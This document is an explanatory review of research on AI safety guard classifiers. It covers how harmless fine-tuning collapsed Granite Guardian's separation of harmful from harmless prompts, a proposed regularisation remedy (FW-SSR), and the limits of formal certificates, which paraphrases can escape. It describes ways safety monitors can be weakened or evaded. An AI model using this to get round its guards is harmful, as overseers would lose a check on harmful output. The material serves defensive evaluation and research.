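Developers may also weaken a guard by accident when they adapt it to a particular field, such as medicine or law. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, an AAAI symposium study, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless training data can have this effect. They fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard for three passes over 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

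They then compared the guards' hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. Their Fisher score divides the distance between the two groups' average states by the spread within the groups:

$$\text{FS} = \frac{\lVert \mu_h - \mu_b \rVert}{\sigma_h + \sigma_b}$$

Here $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average states for harmful and harmless prompts, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$ are their spreads. A higher score means clearer separation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the prompts are arranged relative to one another before and after training. A CKA of 1 means the arrangement is the same, and 0 means there is no similarity. Safety drift measures how far the states moved along 32 directions that the researchers associate with safety.

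The table gives results for the last layer. FW-SSR is the remedy that the researchers propose.

| Guard and version | Refusals | Fisher score | Distance between averages | CKA | Safety drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 85% | 0.68 | 12.19 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, fine-tuned | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.64 |
| Granite Guardian, with FW-SSR | 75% | 0.55 | 11.36 | 0.98 | 30.44 |
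| Llama Guard, original | 5% | 0.62 | 12.34 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned | 15% | 0.47 | 9.97 | 0.83 | 45.99 |
| Llama Guard, with FW-SSR | 25% | 0.54 | 11.25 | 0.83 | 38.00 |
| WildGuard, original | 35% | 0.97 | 11.03 | 1.00 | 0 |
| WildGuard, fine-tuned | 5% | 1.01 | 7.94 | 0.83 | 17.21 |
| WildGuard, with FW-SSR | 20% | 1.08 | 8.64 | 0.86 | 17.17 |

Only Granite Guardian lost the separation completely. Llama Guard's Fisher score fell by about a quarter. In WildGuard, the two averages moved closer together, but the spread within each group also shrank, so the Fisher score rose slightly. Only one of the three models therefore supports the paper's general claim that harmless fine-tuning destroys a guard's safety geometry.

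Granite Guardian's result is surprising because the measures imply that every prompt ended up with almost the same hidden state after only about 190 small updates to the weights. Hossain and colleagues report one training run per guard, so repeating the run would help to rule out a numerical failure.

They suggest that the collapse happens because guards store safety information in a few directions, which fine-tuning then overwrites. In Granite Guardian, the movement along the 32 safety directions was 77% as large as the total movement. But the researchers derived those directions from only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different harmless ones. With so few prompts, the states can vary in at most 57 directions under this method, so the chosen 32 probably also capture much of the ordinary variation in topic and wording.

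The refusal rate is a poor measure of a guard's performance. It comes from a keyword search of the guard's outputs on 20 harmful prompts, and a guard that correctly answers "unsafe" has not refused in the usual sense. This may be why the original Llama Guard refused only 5% of the prompts and gave "ambiguous" outputs for 90%. Its refusal rate also rose after the fine-tuning that supposedly damaged it.

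WildGuard had a larger test, with prompts from four benchmarks and Llama Guard as the judge. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with FW-SSR. This rate again seems to measure whether WildGuard's output was harmful, not whether its verdict was correct. Detection and false positive rates before and after fine-tuning would measure correctness directly.

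The choice of training data also limits the conclusion. Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions, so fine-tuning on it may have turned the guards back into chatbots. A developer adapting a guard to medical conversations would more likely use medical texts with safety labels, which would keep training the guard on its original task.

### Keeping the old representations

FW-SSR, or Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularisation, is a form of representation alignment. It keeps the fine-tuned guard's hidden states close to those of the original guard by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

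$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert F_\ell \odot U_\ell\,\big(h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is one of the safety prompts, $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $U_\ell$ picks out the 32 directions at layer $\ell$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The weights $F_\ell$ penalise movement more in some directions than in others. Hossain and colleagues describe $F_\ell$ as an approximation of Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to a change. But their formula uses only the average squared size of the states in each direction.

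The weight $\lambda_t$ is supposed to rise when the new task and the penalty pull the model in opposite directions. Every 20 steps, the program compares the two gradients and adjusts $\lambda_t$, but smoothing limits each adjustment to 2.5%. If a step is one update of the model's weights, $\lambda_t$ is adjusted about nine times during the run and could rise by at most a quarter. The paper gives no results for a simpler penalty with equal, fixed weights, which might work just as well.

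In the table, FW-SSR restored much of Granite Guardian's separation. A plot of the same layer shows a much smaller recovery. The distance between the averages was 20.39 originally, 0.04 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.80 with FW-SSR. The paper does not explain why the table and plot differ. It also gives no scores on the task that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so part of the benefit may come from the guard learning less.

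Chat models can also lose safety training in this way. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that their safety lasted better when the safety-training data was less similar to the later fine-tuning data. Hossain and colleagues tested guards only on plain prompts. Robustness to misspelling or paraphrase might disappear sooner than the ability to recognise a plain harmful request, so a developer should repeat the tests on altered text after each round of fine-tuning.

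### What a proof can guarantee

Certification replaces a search for failures with a proof that there are none in a defined region. Because it is hard to define such a region in text, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, defined it in representation space. They took the last hidden state $h$, from which a classifier computes its score:

$$s(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The probability $\sigma(z)$ always rises as $z$ rises. Suppose the region is a box in which each coordinate $h_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The lowest score in the box is then at a single corner, where each coordinate takes whichever limit contributes less:

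$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, let $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, with $h_1$ between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. The worst corner is $(1, 2)$, where $z = 0.5$ and the score is 0.62, so the certificate is valid for a threshold of 0.5. If $h_1$ could be as low as 0.5, the lowest score would be 0.38 and the certificate would fail.

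Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and drew boxes around their hidden states for 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen. None passed, either with one large box or with several smaller ones. The classifiers were certain to fail with the single box because it had to contain all 10,000 states, and each classifier had already scored some of those texts far below its threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80.

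Even a successful proof for the largest classifier would have covered few new texts. When the researchers built a box from 9,900 of the toxic texts, it contained the Llama classifier's states for only 23% of the 100 they had held back. Smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. A larger box would include more texts, but also more combinations of coordinates that may match no text, and a single low-scoring combination makes the proof fail.

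The researchers therefore also computed a probabilistic certificate. They modelled the harmful states as a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves). The values $w^\top h + b$ then also follow a Gaussian mixture, so a standard formula gives the share above the threshold. The table gives that share at a threshold that balances misses against false alarms and at a stricter one that catches all 100 harmful test texts. The false positive rates on 100 harmless texts follow from the published accuracy and recall.

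| Classifier | Certified share, balanced | False positives, balanced | Certified share, strict | False positives, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |

The certificate covers only harmful text, so a classifier that flagged everything would receive 100%. BERT's perfect certificate came from a threshold that flagged more than half of the harmless texts. GPT-2 had a better certificate than Llama at both thresholds, although it was much worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. The certificate also depends on harmful texts following the fitted distribution, whereas an attacker would look for unusual ones that score low.

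### From a region to a rewording

Both kinds of certificate cover only the final layer, not the network that turns text into a hidden state. A paraphrase of a covered text can therefore have a hidden state outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap.

They measured it with small classifiers that recognised either medical queries or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They drew a box around each sentence's embedding, tried to prove that the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box, and counted how many automatically altered sentences fell inside any of the boxes.

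| Type of box | Robot questions, boxes proved | Robot questions, variants inside | Medical queries, boxes proved | Medical queries, variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Ten times as wide | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Fitted to altered versions of the sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The very small boxes were easy to prove but contained almost no altered sentences. Boxes fitted to altered versions of a sentence contained many more, but most of the fitted boxes for robot questions could not be proved. A more exact proof program raised the proved shares of fitted boxes to 11.7% and 61.6%. The variant counts include variants in boxes without a proof, so the share of variants with a guarantee is lower than it appears from the table.

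Adversarial training can make proofs easier. Casadio and colleagues trained classifiers on the worst points inside the fitted boxes, much as CAD's developers perturbed its feature vectors. This training allowed proofs for more boxes than data augmentation or training on ordinary boxes of equal width did.

A box may also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In one example, a language model rephrased a question about whether the user was talking to a human as a question about enjoying conversation. If both fall inside a proved box, the classifier is guaranteed to treat them alike, even though only one asks about the other speaker's identity. A guard could likewise be guaranteed to flag a harmless text.

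Certificates also depend on the exact weights. Fine-tuning can change both the final layer and the hidden states, so a developer would have to recompute the regions and repeat the proof. The certificates don't cover harms missing from the examples used to build the regions.

A canonicaliser offers a simpler guarantee for some spelling changes, which applies to the text itself. If it rewrites two texts into the same string, a deterministic guard must give them the same verdict. This holds for every combination of substitutions that the canonicaliser fully reverses, however an attacker finds it, and it remains true after fine-tuning. The shared verdict can still be wrong, and the guarantee does not extend to paraphrases.
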